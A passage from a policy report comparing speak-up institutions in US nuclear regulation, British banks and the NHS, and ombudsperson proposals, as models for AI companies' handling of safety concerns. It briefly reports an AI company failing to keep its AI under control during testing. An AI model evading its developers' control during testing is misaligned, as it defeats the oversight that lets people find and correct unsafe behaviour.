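The senior manager can also ask whether the supervisor seems to be rushing unnecessarily, and whether the employee's earlier appraisals fit the sudden complaint about performance. If the answers are worrying, the company can pause the action while it investigates. Even when the action is fair, the NRC wants managers to consider whether it could discourage other employees from raising concerns.

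### How the NRC looks for fear

NRC inspectors can interview workers alone or in focus groups. The NRC suggests asking what managers do when a safety concern delays the schedule, and whether workers trust the concerns program to keep reports confidential. It prefers that most interviewees be non-supervisors from several departments. Inspectors also look for reasons other than retaliation that workers stay silent. For example, a crew that already works too much overtime may not report a fault if its members will have to fix it.

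The number of allegations that workers bring to the NRC is another clue. Warning signs include a jump that takes a plant to at least double the industry average for the year, or a total more than three times the average for two years running. These warning signs concern external reports, so they don't contradict Stubben and Welch's findings on internal hotlines. The NRC suggests comparing the numbers of internal and external reports. If workers bring many concerns to the agency and few to the company, they probably don't trust the company.

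These comparisons are possible because the NRC collects figures from dozens of similar plants. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2005 Annual Trends Report* analyzed the figures nationally, by region and by site.

Enforcement figures are less helpful. Morgan Lewis counts 73 escalated enforcement actions, the NRC's category for its more serious cases, in 2024 and 71 in 2025. Both totals include violations of every kind, so they don't measure how common retaliation is.

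When the NRC believes that workers at a plant are afraid to speak up, it can send the company a chilling effect letter, describing the problem and asking what the company will do about it. The letter carries no fine, and the NRC can send one without proving that anyone retaliated against a particular person.

### Millstone

The three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut had an employee concerns program when its troubles became public in the 1990s. Its owner, Northeast Utilities, already had a poor record. In 1993 the NRC proposed fining the company $100,000 for its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faulty instruments.

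In 1992 another engineer, George Galatis, noticed that workers refueling Unit 1 routinely moved all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once, which the plant's safety analysis did not allow as a normal practice. The pool could have overheated if its cooling had failed. Galatis pressed managers about it for more than a year before going to the NRC, and filed a formal petition in August 1995. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover the following March. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service, as further problems came to light.

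The NRC's inspector general criticized the agency's handling of the fuel issue. An NRC review group then looked at how Millstone had treated employees who raised concerns, and found that managers had been intolerant of dissent for years.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to pay for an independent group, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. It hired Little Harbor Consultants, whose staff interviewed and surveyed workers, examined how the company handled their concerns, and reported to the NRC as well as to the company.

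The company had to show progress on four things before restart:

- employees were willing to raise concerns;
- managers resolved the concerns effectively;
- the concerns program worked;
- managers could recognize retaliation and deal with it.

The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart in the summer of 1998, more than two years after it shut down. Unit 2 followed in 1999, and Unit 1 never reopened.

In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest to that point, for a long list of safety violations. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $10 million. These penalties were mostly for technical violations and false statements, not for retaliation. The restart condition probably did more to change managers' behavior, because a large reactor loses money every day it is shut down.

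### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. In November 2015, operators were restarting Unit 1 when the water level rose out of control in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Some operators had doubts about the startup plan but felt pushed by managers outside the control room to go ahead.

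NRC staff interviewed operators to find out whether they felt free to object. On March 23, 2016, the agency sent TVA a chilling effect letter. It had concluded that operations department employees did not feel free to raise safety concerns by every available route and believed outside managers were improperly influencing the control room. The NRC asked TVA for a plan to fix these problems.

In July 2017 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) accepted a confirmatory order, a set of legally binding commitments. It did so after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that TVA was not fully complying with a 2009 order about checking disciplinary actions for signs of retaliation.

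Much later, in November 2020, the NRC proposed fining TVA $903,471 for violations during the 2015 startup and for inaccurate information that TVA staff gave the agency about the startup. That August, it had proposed a $606,942 fine over alleged retaliation against two employees in a different part of TVA's nuclear business. TVA contested the retaliation case.

The letter took about four months and the fines took about five years. To punish retaliation, an investigator has to establish what a particular manager knew and intended, but an inspector can simply ask team members whether they are afraid. Similarly, if the safety committee of an AI company's board heard that researchers had stopped objecting to launches, it could send someone from outside their department to interview them, without first deciding whether anyone had broken a rule.

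Watts Bar also had resident inspectors and a concerns program throughout, but the operators still felt that they had to go along with the startup.

### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

Since then the NRC has reduced its inspections. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to look for improvements, and in May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations and guidance (Federal Register, 2026). The NRC can't change section 211, which is a statute, but it can rewrite 10 CFR 50.7 and the 2005 guidance, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on them.

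In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks in each procedure. The commission approved further cuts on March 25, 2026 (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The combined changes reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

Workers' freedom to speak up now gets less attention in NRC inspections. Four inspectors used to visit each site every two years to examine how the company handled problems, and the work environment was one of the four areas they covered. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, describes the new arrangement, in which two inspectors cover only the corrective action program. The visits now happen every three years. The NRC first budgeted 105 to 121 hours for each visit, then cut this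 to 64 to 81 hours in September 2026.

The NRC still keeps the work environment among the manual's objectives and has a separate procedure for when inspectors come across signs of fear. Inspectors may also examine the work environment as one of the seven to nine issues they follow up at each site every year, but they can choose other issues instead, so a plant could now go years without a systematic check.

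NRC staff justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved record. The average yearly number of performance indicators outside the best category, "green", was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors earned the highest overall rating, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

That is a good argument for inspecting reliable equipment less often, but a weaker one for asking workers fewer questions. Performance indicators mostly record things that have already gone wrong, such as unplanned shutdowns, and workers can become afraid to report problems well before the problems show up in the indicators. One commissioner saw a similar danger in a proposal to abolish the program that looks for common causes behind inspection findings. In a vote the NRC published, the commissioner called the program too subjective but wanted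 to keep it, arguing that no other part of the oversight process captures safety culture.

### David Robinson's call for nuclear-style safety

On October 3, 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. He led transparency work on the safety team and the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, and he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

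Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson thinks this no longer works now that the models are so capable, and cites OpenAI's failure to keep its AI under control during testing. Nuclear plants have layers of backup, and their operators plan slowly, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from these operators. Robinson's essay calls this kind of preparation "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

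OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, according to News Radio 830 KHVH's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests. OpenAI does sometimes stop, then, but Robinson's complaint is about how much care it takes between such decisions, as the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

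Robinson sees the problem as one of culture, deeper than particular rules or new laws. In the nuclear industry, the NRC similarly lists an environment where people can raise concerns as one of the traits of a good safety culture. A concerns program is also a layer of backup in Robinson's sense, because it gives a company another chance to catch a mistake that a manager has missed or approved.

### How far the comparison holds

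An AI company differs from a nuclear plant in ways that affect what happens to a worker's report.

| | US nuclear plant | US AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A license from the NRC | No license needed to train or release a model |
| Government inspectors on site | At least two at each operating reactor | None |
| Technical limits | Detailed, and binding under the license | Mostly in frameworks that the company writes and can revise |
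| Who can stop unsafe work | The company or the NRC | Mainly the company |

The most serious difference is that AI companies have no regulator like the NRC. Millstone's managers had to win back their workers' trust because the NRC would not let the reactors run otherwise. A California engineer can call the Attorney General's hotline, but the person who answers isn't on site to talk to the test team. An AI company's board therefore has to do much of what the NRC does for a nuclear plant. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could set a condition like Millstone's and hold back a major model until the committee has evidence that the model's testers felt free to object.

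AI companies lack settled rules, which makes their employees' reports harder to judge. A nuclear technician can point to a test that the license requires at fixed intervals, while an engineer at an AI company may have to argue that a substitute test was inadequate. AI companies therefore need a formal process for disagreement more than nuclear plants do. An engineer could put the objection in writing, and a qualified person who took no part in the decision could answer it before the model is released.

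Nuclear power is also an imperfect model. The NRC was slow to act on the fuel practice at Millstone, and it now inspects less. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) described itself, as AI companies might describe themselves, as "built for speed without sacrificing safety".

AI companies could adopt several of the nuclear industry's practices without waiting for a regulator. Nuclear companies run concerns programs that the NRC doesn't require, though they do so with NRC inspectors on site. An AI company could open its channel to contractors and ask departing employees about safety problems they had not felt able to raise. It could also judge urgent reports quickly, as nuclear control room staff do. If a report disputes a safety test of a model about to launch, someone with the power to delay the launch would decide the same day whether the remaining evidence still shows that the model is safe.

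The check on dismissals may be the easiest measure to start with, because it needs no new office and takes a senior manager's time only when someone proposes to punish or move an employee who has raised a concern.

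## Named speak-up roles in British banks and hospitals

US nuclear plants can choose whether to have an employee concerns program, but since 2016 British banks, insurers and hospitals have had to appoint a named person to a speak-up role. At banks and insurers, this person is the whistleblowers' champion, normally an outside director, who oversees the reporting channel. In the National Health Service (NHS) in England, it is the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, who listens to staff and takes their concerns to people who can act on them.

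### What the whistleblowers' champion does

In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that finance needed a significant change in its attitude to whistleblowing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, responded with new rules. Firms had to appoint a whistleblowing champion by March 7, 2016, and the other rules took effect that September. Most firms already had a reporting channel, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Whistleblowing in deposit takers*, so the champion was the main change.

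Under the FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, the champion has "responsibility for ensuring and overseeing the integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's whistleblowing policies, including its protections against retaliation. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director if the firm has one. The champion should have enough authority and information to do the job, and access to independent legal advice.

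The champion doesn't have to receive reports, investigate them or speak to the people who made them. The FCA's *PS15/24* explains that the regulator narrowed the role after many firms and others objected that some of the tasks in its draft rules didn't suit a non-executive.

The firm itself runs the channel. Among other things, it must:

- accept confidential and anonymous reports, by more than one means;
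- give the reporter feedback where this is feasible and appropriate;
- report to its board at least once a year on how well the arrangements work, without exposing any reporter;
- tell the FCA promptly when it contests and loses an employment tribunal case over retaliation against a whistleblower.

Anyone, including people outside the firm, may use the channel, and they can report breaches of the firm's own policies. A bank engineer could therefore report that colleagues had skipped a test required only by internal policy.

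The yearly report covers the system, so directors could read it without learning of any particular case. The champion's personal accountability matters more. At a bank, the regulators approve whoever holds the post and can act against that person individually.

### The Barclays case

Barclays had a whistleblowing champion, Mike Ashley, who also chaired the board's audit committee, according to BloombergQuint's *Staley’s Whistle-Blower Hunt Places His Barclays Tenure at Risk* (2017). Its compliance department had a specialist whistleblowing team. Even so, the chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to unmask an anonymous critic in the summer of 2016.

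According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), a director received a letter on June 21 signed "John Q. Public", from someone claiming to represent a shareholder. It raised concerns about a newly hired executive and about how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The compliance department received the letter the same day and opened a whistleblowing case. By June 23 Staley also had a copy. He answered questions from the board about it and emailed it to a friend outside the bank.

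A second letter with similar concerns, apparently from a group of employees, reached the New York office on June 24. Staley suspected that outsiders were campaigning to damage his hiring strategy. On June 28 he told the bank's security staff to find out who had written the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him to stop, and he did.

On July 5 the whistleblowing team sent Staley the champion's monthly report, which listed both letters as open cases. Three days later the compliance department told him that the allegations about the hiring process looked unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author in a case like this. Staley took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. On July 11 he told security staff that he had clearance, and they resumed the search.

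A Barclays analyst in the United States then got help from the Postal Inspection Service by describing the letter as a threat to the bank, according to Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*. By July 27 Staley knew when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. Security staff tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and the search ended in early August without identifying who wrote the letter.

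Barclays later disclosed that its board learned of the search in early 2017 because an employee raised a concern about the bank's whistleblowing procedures. The board hired an outside law firm to investigate and notified the regulators.

In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley a combined £642,430. The Bank of England announced that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence but had not breached the rule on integrity. As a subject of the letter, he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the investigation. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus, but he kept his job. The FCA later banned him from holding senior posts over a separate matter.

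New York's financial regulator fined Barclays itself $15 million in December 2018 and criticized the board more harshly. KYC360's *New Lessons from the Barclays Whistleblowing Case* (2019) summarizes the regulator's findings. The directors had reason to question Staley about the letter, but then failed to keep him out of the investigation. The bank's procedures did not cover complaints about its top managers, or complaints that executives received directly. Barclays had also exempted directors and its most senior managers from whistleblowing training.

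The case only partly tests the British rule, because most of the rule took effect a month after the search ended, and the bank's policy at the time protected only employees. The case still shows a weakness in the champion's job description, since a champion who checks that staff follow the procedures can miss a situation the procedures don't cover. The champion's monthly report went to the man one of the letters accused. The compliance staff who talked Staley out of the first search could have alerted an outside director that day, but the board as a whole heard nothing for about six months.

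Barclays then changed its procedures so that staff would not pass a report up to the person it accused, according to Orrick (2018). Until the end of 2020, the bank had to tell the British regulators every year about any accusation against a senior manager and any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Its champions had to vouch personally for the system each year.

AI companies could adopt both the change to escalation and the duty to disclose attempts to identify whistleblowers. OpenAI's 2026 policy does not explicitly ban such attempts, so its security staff would have no rule to cite if an executive ordered one. A company could also require anyone who receives such an order to tell an outside director within a day.

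### How champions have worked at other firms

The FCA reviewed a group of banks in 2018. According to its report, *Retail and Wholesale Banking*, each had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and most champions understood the job. One firm had contacted people who had made reports to ask whether they had suffered for it. Another checked whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after each investigation. But some firms were only then preparing their first yearly report for the board, and some yearly reports contained too little information. Most firms still needed to improve how they documented their investigations.

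Employees gave a worse account. The whistleblowing charity Protect studied 352 finance workers who called its advice line between 2017 and 2019. Its *Silence in the City 2* (2020) reports that callers had raised 93% of the concerns with their employer, up from 78% in its 2012 study. A third of callers said their employer had ignored the concern, and 70% said they had suffered retaliation, lost their job or resigned. Within that total, the share who had faced victimization or discipline rose from 22% in 2014–2016 to 31%, according to HR Magazine's *Rise in whistleblower victimisation calls for review to legislation*.

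People seldom call an advice line when their employer has thanked them and fixed the problem, so these percentages overstate how often whistleblowers in finance suffer. The comparison over time is more useful because both groups were callers, and it shows no sign that treatment improved after the rules took effect.

Some campaigners think the role's design is flawed. Georgina Halford-Hall, who runs WhistleblowersUK, told Euromoney's *Whistleblowing* that she was very skeptical of champions employed by the bank, and that many champions come from management.

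Nobody publishes a count of the reports that staff make inside British banks, but the FCA counts the external reports it receives. Its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) records 1,375 in the year to March 2026, up 22%, and direct action in 42% of the cases closed that year. The FCA interprets the increase as a sign that people trust it, but the increase might equally reflect less trust in firms' own channels.

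The FCA surveyed about 1,000 wholesale finance firms on bullying, discrimination and similar misconduct from 2021 to 2023. Firms learned of 16% of the incidents through whistleblowing channels and most through grievances and other formal complaints, according to A&O Shearman's *The FCA’s non-financial misconduct survey*.

### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The lawyer Robert Francis, who had led the public inquiry into deadly failures of care at Stafford Hospital, published a review of whistleblowing in the NHS in February 2015. He recommended that every NHS trust, the kind of public body that runs hospitals, appoint someone staff could take concerns to, and that a national officer support these people. Since 2016, every trust has had to appoint one, known as a guardian. The National Guardian's Office trained and advised the guardians.

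Guardians make sure that people who speak up are "listened to, thanked and supported" (National Guardian's Office, *Annual Report 2026*, 2026). Suppose a nurse tells a guardian that a ward is too short of staff to check patients' medicines properly. The guardian and the nurse agree on how much to reveal. The guardian then takes the concern to a manager who can act on it, presses for a timely answer and passes it on to the nurse. The guardian doesn't normally investigate and can't order anyone to add staff.

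If the manager does nothing, the guardian can take the concern to the chief executive or the chair, since national guidance gives guardians direct access to both. Under the guidance, guardians should also report to the board in person at least twice a year. Each trust should also have a non-executive director responsible for speaking up, so the NHS has both guardians and a role similar to the champion in banks.

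Some of the more than 1,300 guardians do the job full time, and others fit it around another post. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence* quotes a study that found "wide variability" in how trusts had set up and resourced the role. GSL has an interest in this criticism because it supplies outside guardians to NHS organizations, but the study was independent.

### What the guardians' figures show

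The National Guardian’s Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine years, each running from April to March.

| Year | Cases | Anonymous | About patient safety or quality | Reporter perceived retaliation | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | – |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 12.2% | 28.8% | 4.6% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
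| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 11.7% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 19.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

The number of cases has grown more than fivefold, and the number about patient safety or quality has almost tripled, to 6,618. Most people who use a guardian give their name, at least to the guardian.

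A government minister described the share of people reporting harm as "low and stable" in the foreword to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). That description fits the recorded cases, but guardians can record only the retaliation they hear about. A nurse who loses a promotion a year after the case closes may never go back to tell them. In Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026), 71% of whistleblowers, from all sectors, said they had suffered victimization, suspension, dismissal or forced resignation. The true rate of retaliation in the NHS probably lies between the guardians' 2.9% and Protect's 71%, but these sources don't support a much narrower estimate.

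The last column of the table shows the most worrying change, which is that fewer people now say they would speak up again. Most of the recent shift has been toward "I don't know", while the share who answer "no" has stayed at about 3%. The figure is a rough guide because only about a quarter of cases produce any feedback.

Surveys of all staff, including those who never see a guardian, show little sign of progress. In the NHS Staff Survey, roughly six in ten staff said between 2021 and 2024 that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and only about half were confident that their organization would address it. The National Guardian's Office acknowledged in *Speaking Up annual data report published* (2025) that confidence in organizations to address concerns was declining.

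A 2026 survey by the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, asked two groups of hospital doctors about bullying and discrimination. Among those who had kept quiet about an incident, 67% thought reporting would make no difference, and more than half feared for their careers or relationships with colleagues (Doctors' Association UK, *Speaking out should not put doctors' careers at risk*, 2026). Also in October 2026, staff at the group that runs St George's Hospital in London told its board in public that colleagues who raised concerns had faced repercussions (McCarthy, *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions*, 2026).

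### The Letby case

In 2023 and 2024, juries convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies and trying to murder others in 2015 and 2016. Letby denies the crimes. Senior doctors had told managers that they suspected her, but executives made the doctors apologize to her before the hospital finally brought in the police in 2017.

After the 2023 verdicts, critics questioned whether a guardian could help in such a case, since the guardian would be employed by the same hospital whose executives the doctors were challenging. The deaths occurred before trusts had to have guardians, so the case doesn't show that a guardian failed. But the doctors already had access to the executives, so someone who could only take their concern to those same executives would have added little. They needed a person who could take it to the non-executive directors or the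 police over the executives' objections.

The Thirlwall Inquiry, the public inquiry into the case, has since published its final report. *Chapter 37*, on the training and regulation of managers, says the pressure on the NHS is probably greater now than in 2016. Guardians still depend on these busy managers to act.

### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office. The office closed on June 30, 2026, but guardians remain because the NHS's standard contract for 2026/27 still requires them.

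NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who is responsible for supporting and overseeing guardians. NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, now hosts guardians' basic training, advises them and collects figures from trusts. Trusts must publish their guardians' contact details and see that they are properly trained. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checks the arrangements. The Office's reviews of how particular organizations treated people who spoke up have stopped. The national collection of figures from family doctors' practices and private providers has also stopped for 2026/27.

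Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that the takeover would have a "chilling effect". A guardian in conflict with a chief executive could once seek advice from an office that had no responsibility for running hospitals. That guardian must now ask NHS England, which promises to keep its confidential advice separate from its work as a regulator. It is too early to know whether guardians trust this promise, since the first figures from the new system cover only the months since April.

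### The two roles compared

| | Whistleblowers' champion | Freedom to Speak Up Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Usually an outside director, though the firm pays the fee | Usually an employee of the trust; sometimes an outside contractor |
| Time | Part of a part-time directorship | From a few hours a week to full time |
| Contact with staff | None required | The main part of the job |
| Power | Oversees the procedures; a vote on the board, if a director | Can press managers and go over their heads, but can't order anything |
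| Access to the board | Usually a member of it | Reports in person, with direct access to the chief executive and chair |
| Accountable to | The board and the financial regulators | The trust, which inspectors check |

The two roles compensate for each other's weaknesses. The champion has authority but may hear only what compliance staff pass on. The guardian hears from employees directly but has no one else inside the organization to go to if the chief executive is the problem and no outside director will listen.

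### Appointing a champion at an AI company

Appointing a champion would be quick and inexpensive, because an existing director could take the role. OpenAI could choose a member of its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic could choose a director elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither company should choose an executive, however senior.

The board would then have to define powers that the British rule leaves vague. In light of the Barclays case, the most important is that reports about the chief executive or another top manager go to the champion rather than to the person they concern. The champion should also be able to read any file, rather than rely on a monthly summary, and to hire outside experts, as an audit committee can.

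Under the British rule, a champion might first learn of a skipped safety test from a summary weeks after the model's release. An AI company would therefore also have to send the champion any open report about an imminent launch the same day. The job would still take only a few days in most months, but the champion would have to be reachable before each launch.

If an American AI company appointed a champion, no regulator could approve that person and hold them to account, as British regulators can. The company could instead publish the champion's name and a yearly statement on how the system had worked. This would be a weak substitute, though a listed company's directors would at least be wary of signing a false statement.

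### Appointing a guardian at an AI company

A guardian would need a salary, protected time and clearance to see sensitive material. Anthropic's staff have to leave technical details out of their noncompliance reports, but they could explain a breach in person to a cleared guardian. The guardian could then describe the problem to an investigator without naming the source.

The NHS figures give a rough idea of the workload. Trusts recorded 33,609 cases in 2025/26, and the NHS in England employs about 1.5 million people. At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 employees could expect about 110 cases a year. If the mix of cases were also the same, about 20 would concern the safety of the company's products, and most of the rest would concern colleagues' behavior and working conditions.

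The guardian should hear ordinary workplace concerns as well as AI safety ones. If people visit the guardian about everything from bullying to overwork, nobody can infer from a visit that someone has reported a dangerous model.

The board's safety committee, not management, should appoint the guardian, set the guardian's pay and approve any dismissal. The guardian should be free to call the champion without telling anyone first. Even so, the guardian would work every day alongside the people whose decisions are in question. Some proposals would avoid this by placing an ombudsperson outside the company.

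### Whether a named person increases reporting

Not all of the fivefold growth in guardians' cases is evidence that a named person brings out concerns that would otherwise stay hidden. Part of the growth came from more organizations joining the scheme. Those outside NHS trusts reported 167 cases in 2019/20 and 4,161 in 2025/26. Trusts also appointed more full-time guardians, who have time to record more conversations. Cases at trusts alone still more than doubled over those six years, from 15,089 to 33,609.

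Without a guardian, some of these people would have told a manager or a union representative, and their reports would not have been counted. All trusts had to appoint guardians at around the same time, so there are no similar trusts without them to compare against. Survey answers barely changed while cases almost doubled between 2021/22 and 2024/25, which suggests that guardians have not changed how safe the average employee feels.

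The evidence on champions is weaker. The share of Protect's callers who had gone to their employer rose from 78% to 93%, which is consistent with the rules having encouraged internal reports. But banks also changed their hotlines and training in those years, so the champions' own effect is unknown.

A named guardian probably brings out some reports that would otherwise go unmade, because a frightened employee can ask what will happen before deciding whether to report. An AI company could learn more about this effect than the NHS has by having its guardian ask everyone who comes, "Whom would you have told if I weren't here?" The answers would be imperfect, but a steady number of people saying "nobody" would be better evidence of the effect than a rising total of reports.

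## Proposals for an independent ombudsperson

An ombudsperson is a neutral person, outside the management chain, who hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do about them. The job resembles that of an NHS guardian, but its professional rules are stricter about confidentiality and neutrality. No AI company appears to have appointed an ombudsperson for safety concerns or promised to, and most proposals for one are brief. AI employees currently have to rely mostly on outside nonprofits for confidential advice.

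### What an ombudsperson does

The profession, which prefers the word "ombuds", works to four standards. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) writes them into a model law, the Organizational Ombuds Practices Act, and urges every state to adopt it:

- Independence: the ombudsperson reports to top leadership, manages the office's own budget and holds no other job that could compromise the role.
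- Impartiality: they promote fair procedures but do not advocate for anyone, including the person who came to them.
- Informality: they don't conduct formal investigations, make policy or take part in discipline, and they keep no permanent records of confidential conversations.
- Confidentiality: they don't reveal who came or what was discussed, and they resist demands to do so.

Suppose the engineer whose colleagues skipped a safety test goes to an ombudsperson. Unlike a hotline, an ombudsperson doesn't have to open a case. They might explain which policy covers the test, or what usually happens after a formal report. With the engineer's permission, they could ask the head of testing whether the model due out on Friday has had the test, without naming the engineer. They couldn't establish who broke a rule, which is an investigator's job, or take the engineer's side, as the engineer's own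 lawyer would.

An ombudsperson can also alert the board to patterns. If people from three teams mention dropped tests in the same month, the ombudsperson can warn the directors that testing is slipping, even if none of those people is willing to file a report.

If the engineer refuses permission, the ombudsperson can normally act only in ways that hide the engineer's identity. The model law makes an exception when serious harm appears imminent, allowing the ombudsperson to disclose as little confidential information as possible. At an AI company, the exception might cover a dangerous model a few days from release. The ombudsperson alone decides whether the risk is serious and imminent enough, and would need a technical expert to consult first.

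### Whether telling an ombudsperson counts as telling the company

A company that has "notice" of a problem may have a legal duty to act on it, and can't later claim that it didn't know. Under the model law, telling an ombudsperson about a problem does not count as notice to the company unless another law expressly requires it to, which is why an engineer can talk to the ombudsperson off the record.

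Telling only the ombudsperson also carries a risk for the engineer. If a manager fires the engineer a week later, the company can argue that it knew of no concern and so could not have retaliated. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the conversation, because an ombudsperson who follows the professional standards has no authority over the engineer and no power to investigate or correct the problem. The ombudsperson should explain this at the start of the first conversation and tell the engineer where to make a formal report.

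Putting the ombudsperson under the compliance department, which receives notice on the company's behalf, can make it unclear whether the ombudsperson does too. The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) describes growing evidence of such arrangements and warns that they make it harder for the profession to argue that an ombuds office does not receive notice. The standards it proposed had the ombudsperson report to "the highest authority possible", which in a company is the board. The American Bar Association's model law calls only for reporting to the highest level of senior leadership needed to ensure independence. An AI company should follow the stricter wording, because some concerns will be about the chief executive.

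### Whether a court can make an ombudsperson testify

The ombuds office at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas shows how such an office can work in a technical business and how uncertain its confidentiality is. It opened in 1985 and was headed by a vice president who was independent of human resources and had direct access to the company's president. By 1991, when a federal judge in Missouri described the office, it had received about 4,800 communications, or roughly 800 a year.

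The judge was deciding whether a dismissed employee, Mary Kientzy, could question the ombudsperson under oath. He refused, using a traditional test with four conditions:

1. The people talking believed that nobody would disclose the conversation.
2. Their relationship depends on confidentiality.
3. Society has an interest in fostering that kind of relationship.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court decide the case correctly.

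Six years later, in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas*, a federal appeals court refused to recognize the privilege in another dismissed employee's case against the same company. The court was not convinced that ombuds offices needed the privilege, since they could still promise to keep conversations from management.

In both cases the former employee wanted the ombudsperson's evidence, so secrecy can work against the people it is supposed to protect. An engineer who sues for retaliation may need the ombudsperson to confirm that the engineer raised the concern before being dismissed. Under the model law, the ombudsperson could refuse, and the engineer could not waive the secrecy. An engineer who talks to an ombudsperson should therefore keep a dated note of the conversation that leaves out technical secrets.

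The American Bar Association concedes that the privilege is hard to assert, because some states don't recognize such privileges and the ombudsperson has to convince a court in each case on its facts. Its model law would establish the privilege by statute, so ombudspersons wouldn't have to make that argument each time. The association's delegates adopted the resolution unanimously on February 9, 2026, according to the International Ombuds Association. *ABA Ombuds Committee Signals Pivot to State Legislative Strategy* (2026) reports that the bar association's ombuds committee then set aside its March 24 meeting to plan how to get the law through state legislatures. The model law has force only in states that enact it, and even then it can't bind a federal court deciding a federal claim.

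### An ombudsperson inside each company

The model law is the most detailed template for an ombudsperson inside an AI company, although it doesn't require any organization to appoint one. The company must select the ombudsperson in a way that preserves independence, but no clause limits its power to dismiss them, which is a serious gap. The model law wouldn't prevent a company from dismissing an ombudsperson who keeps asking about a missing test before a profitable launch.

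The company pays the ombudsperson, so some risk of capture will remain whatever the rules are. As with a guardian, it would help if the board's safety committee controlled the appointment, pay and dismissal. A fixed term and a budget set several years ahead would reduce the risk further. The budget should include money for a lawyer. The model law's official comments are inconsistent about when the ombudsperson gets separate counsel. They first suggest that this happens when the company's general counsel agrees that their interests diverge, and then that the ombudsperson must be free to decide alone. Only the second rule would help in a dispute with the company, because the first depends on the general counsel's agreement.

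The company should also forbid retaliation against people for visiting the office, since the law may not prohibit it. The University of California's declaration of best practices for ombuds offices has a separate section on such retaliation.

An ombudsperson inside the company can have security clearance and talk to technical staff, which addresses much of the worry about expertise and trade secrets. Most people trained in resolving workplace disputes could not tell whether a substitute test was adequate, but they could ask someone who can. They would have to ask carefully, because a precise question could identify the engineer who raised the concern.

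The ombudsperson can't order anyone to run a safety test, which is a decision for management and the board. But the office's charter could require executives to answer a safety question from the ombudsperson within two working days, and let the ombudsperson go to the chair of the safety committee if they don't.

An ombudsperson could add to what compliance teams do, though companies might object that these teams already hear concerns. Compliance staff can't offer a conversation that has no formal consequences, and employees may doubt whose side they are on. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for running its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An ombudsperson's role overlaps more with a guardian's than with a compliance team's, so a company that already has a good guardian would gain less from adding an ombudsperson.

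### An ombudsperson outside the company

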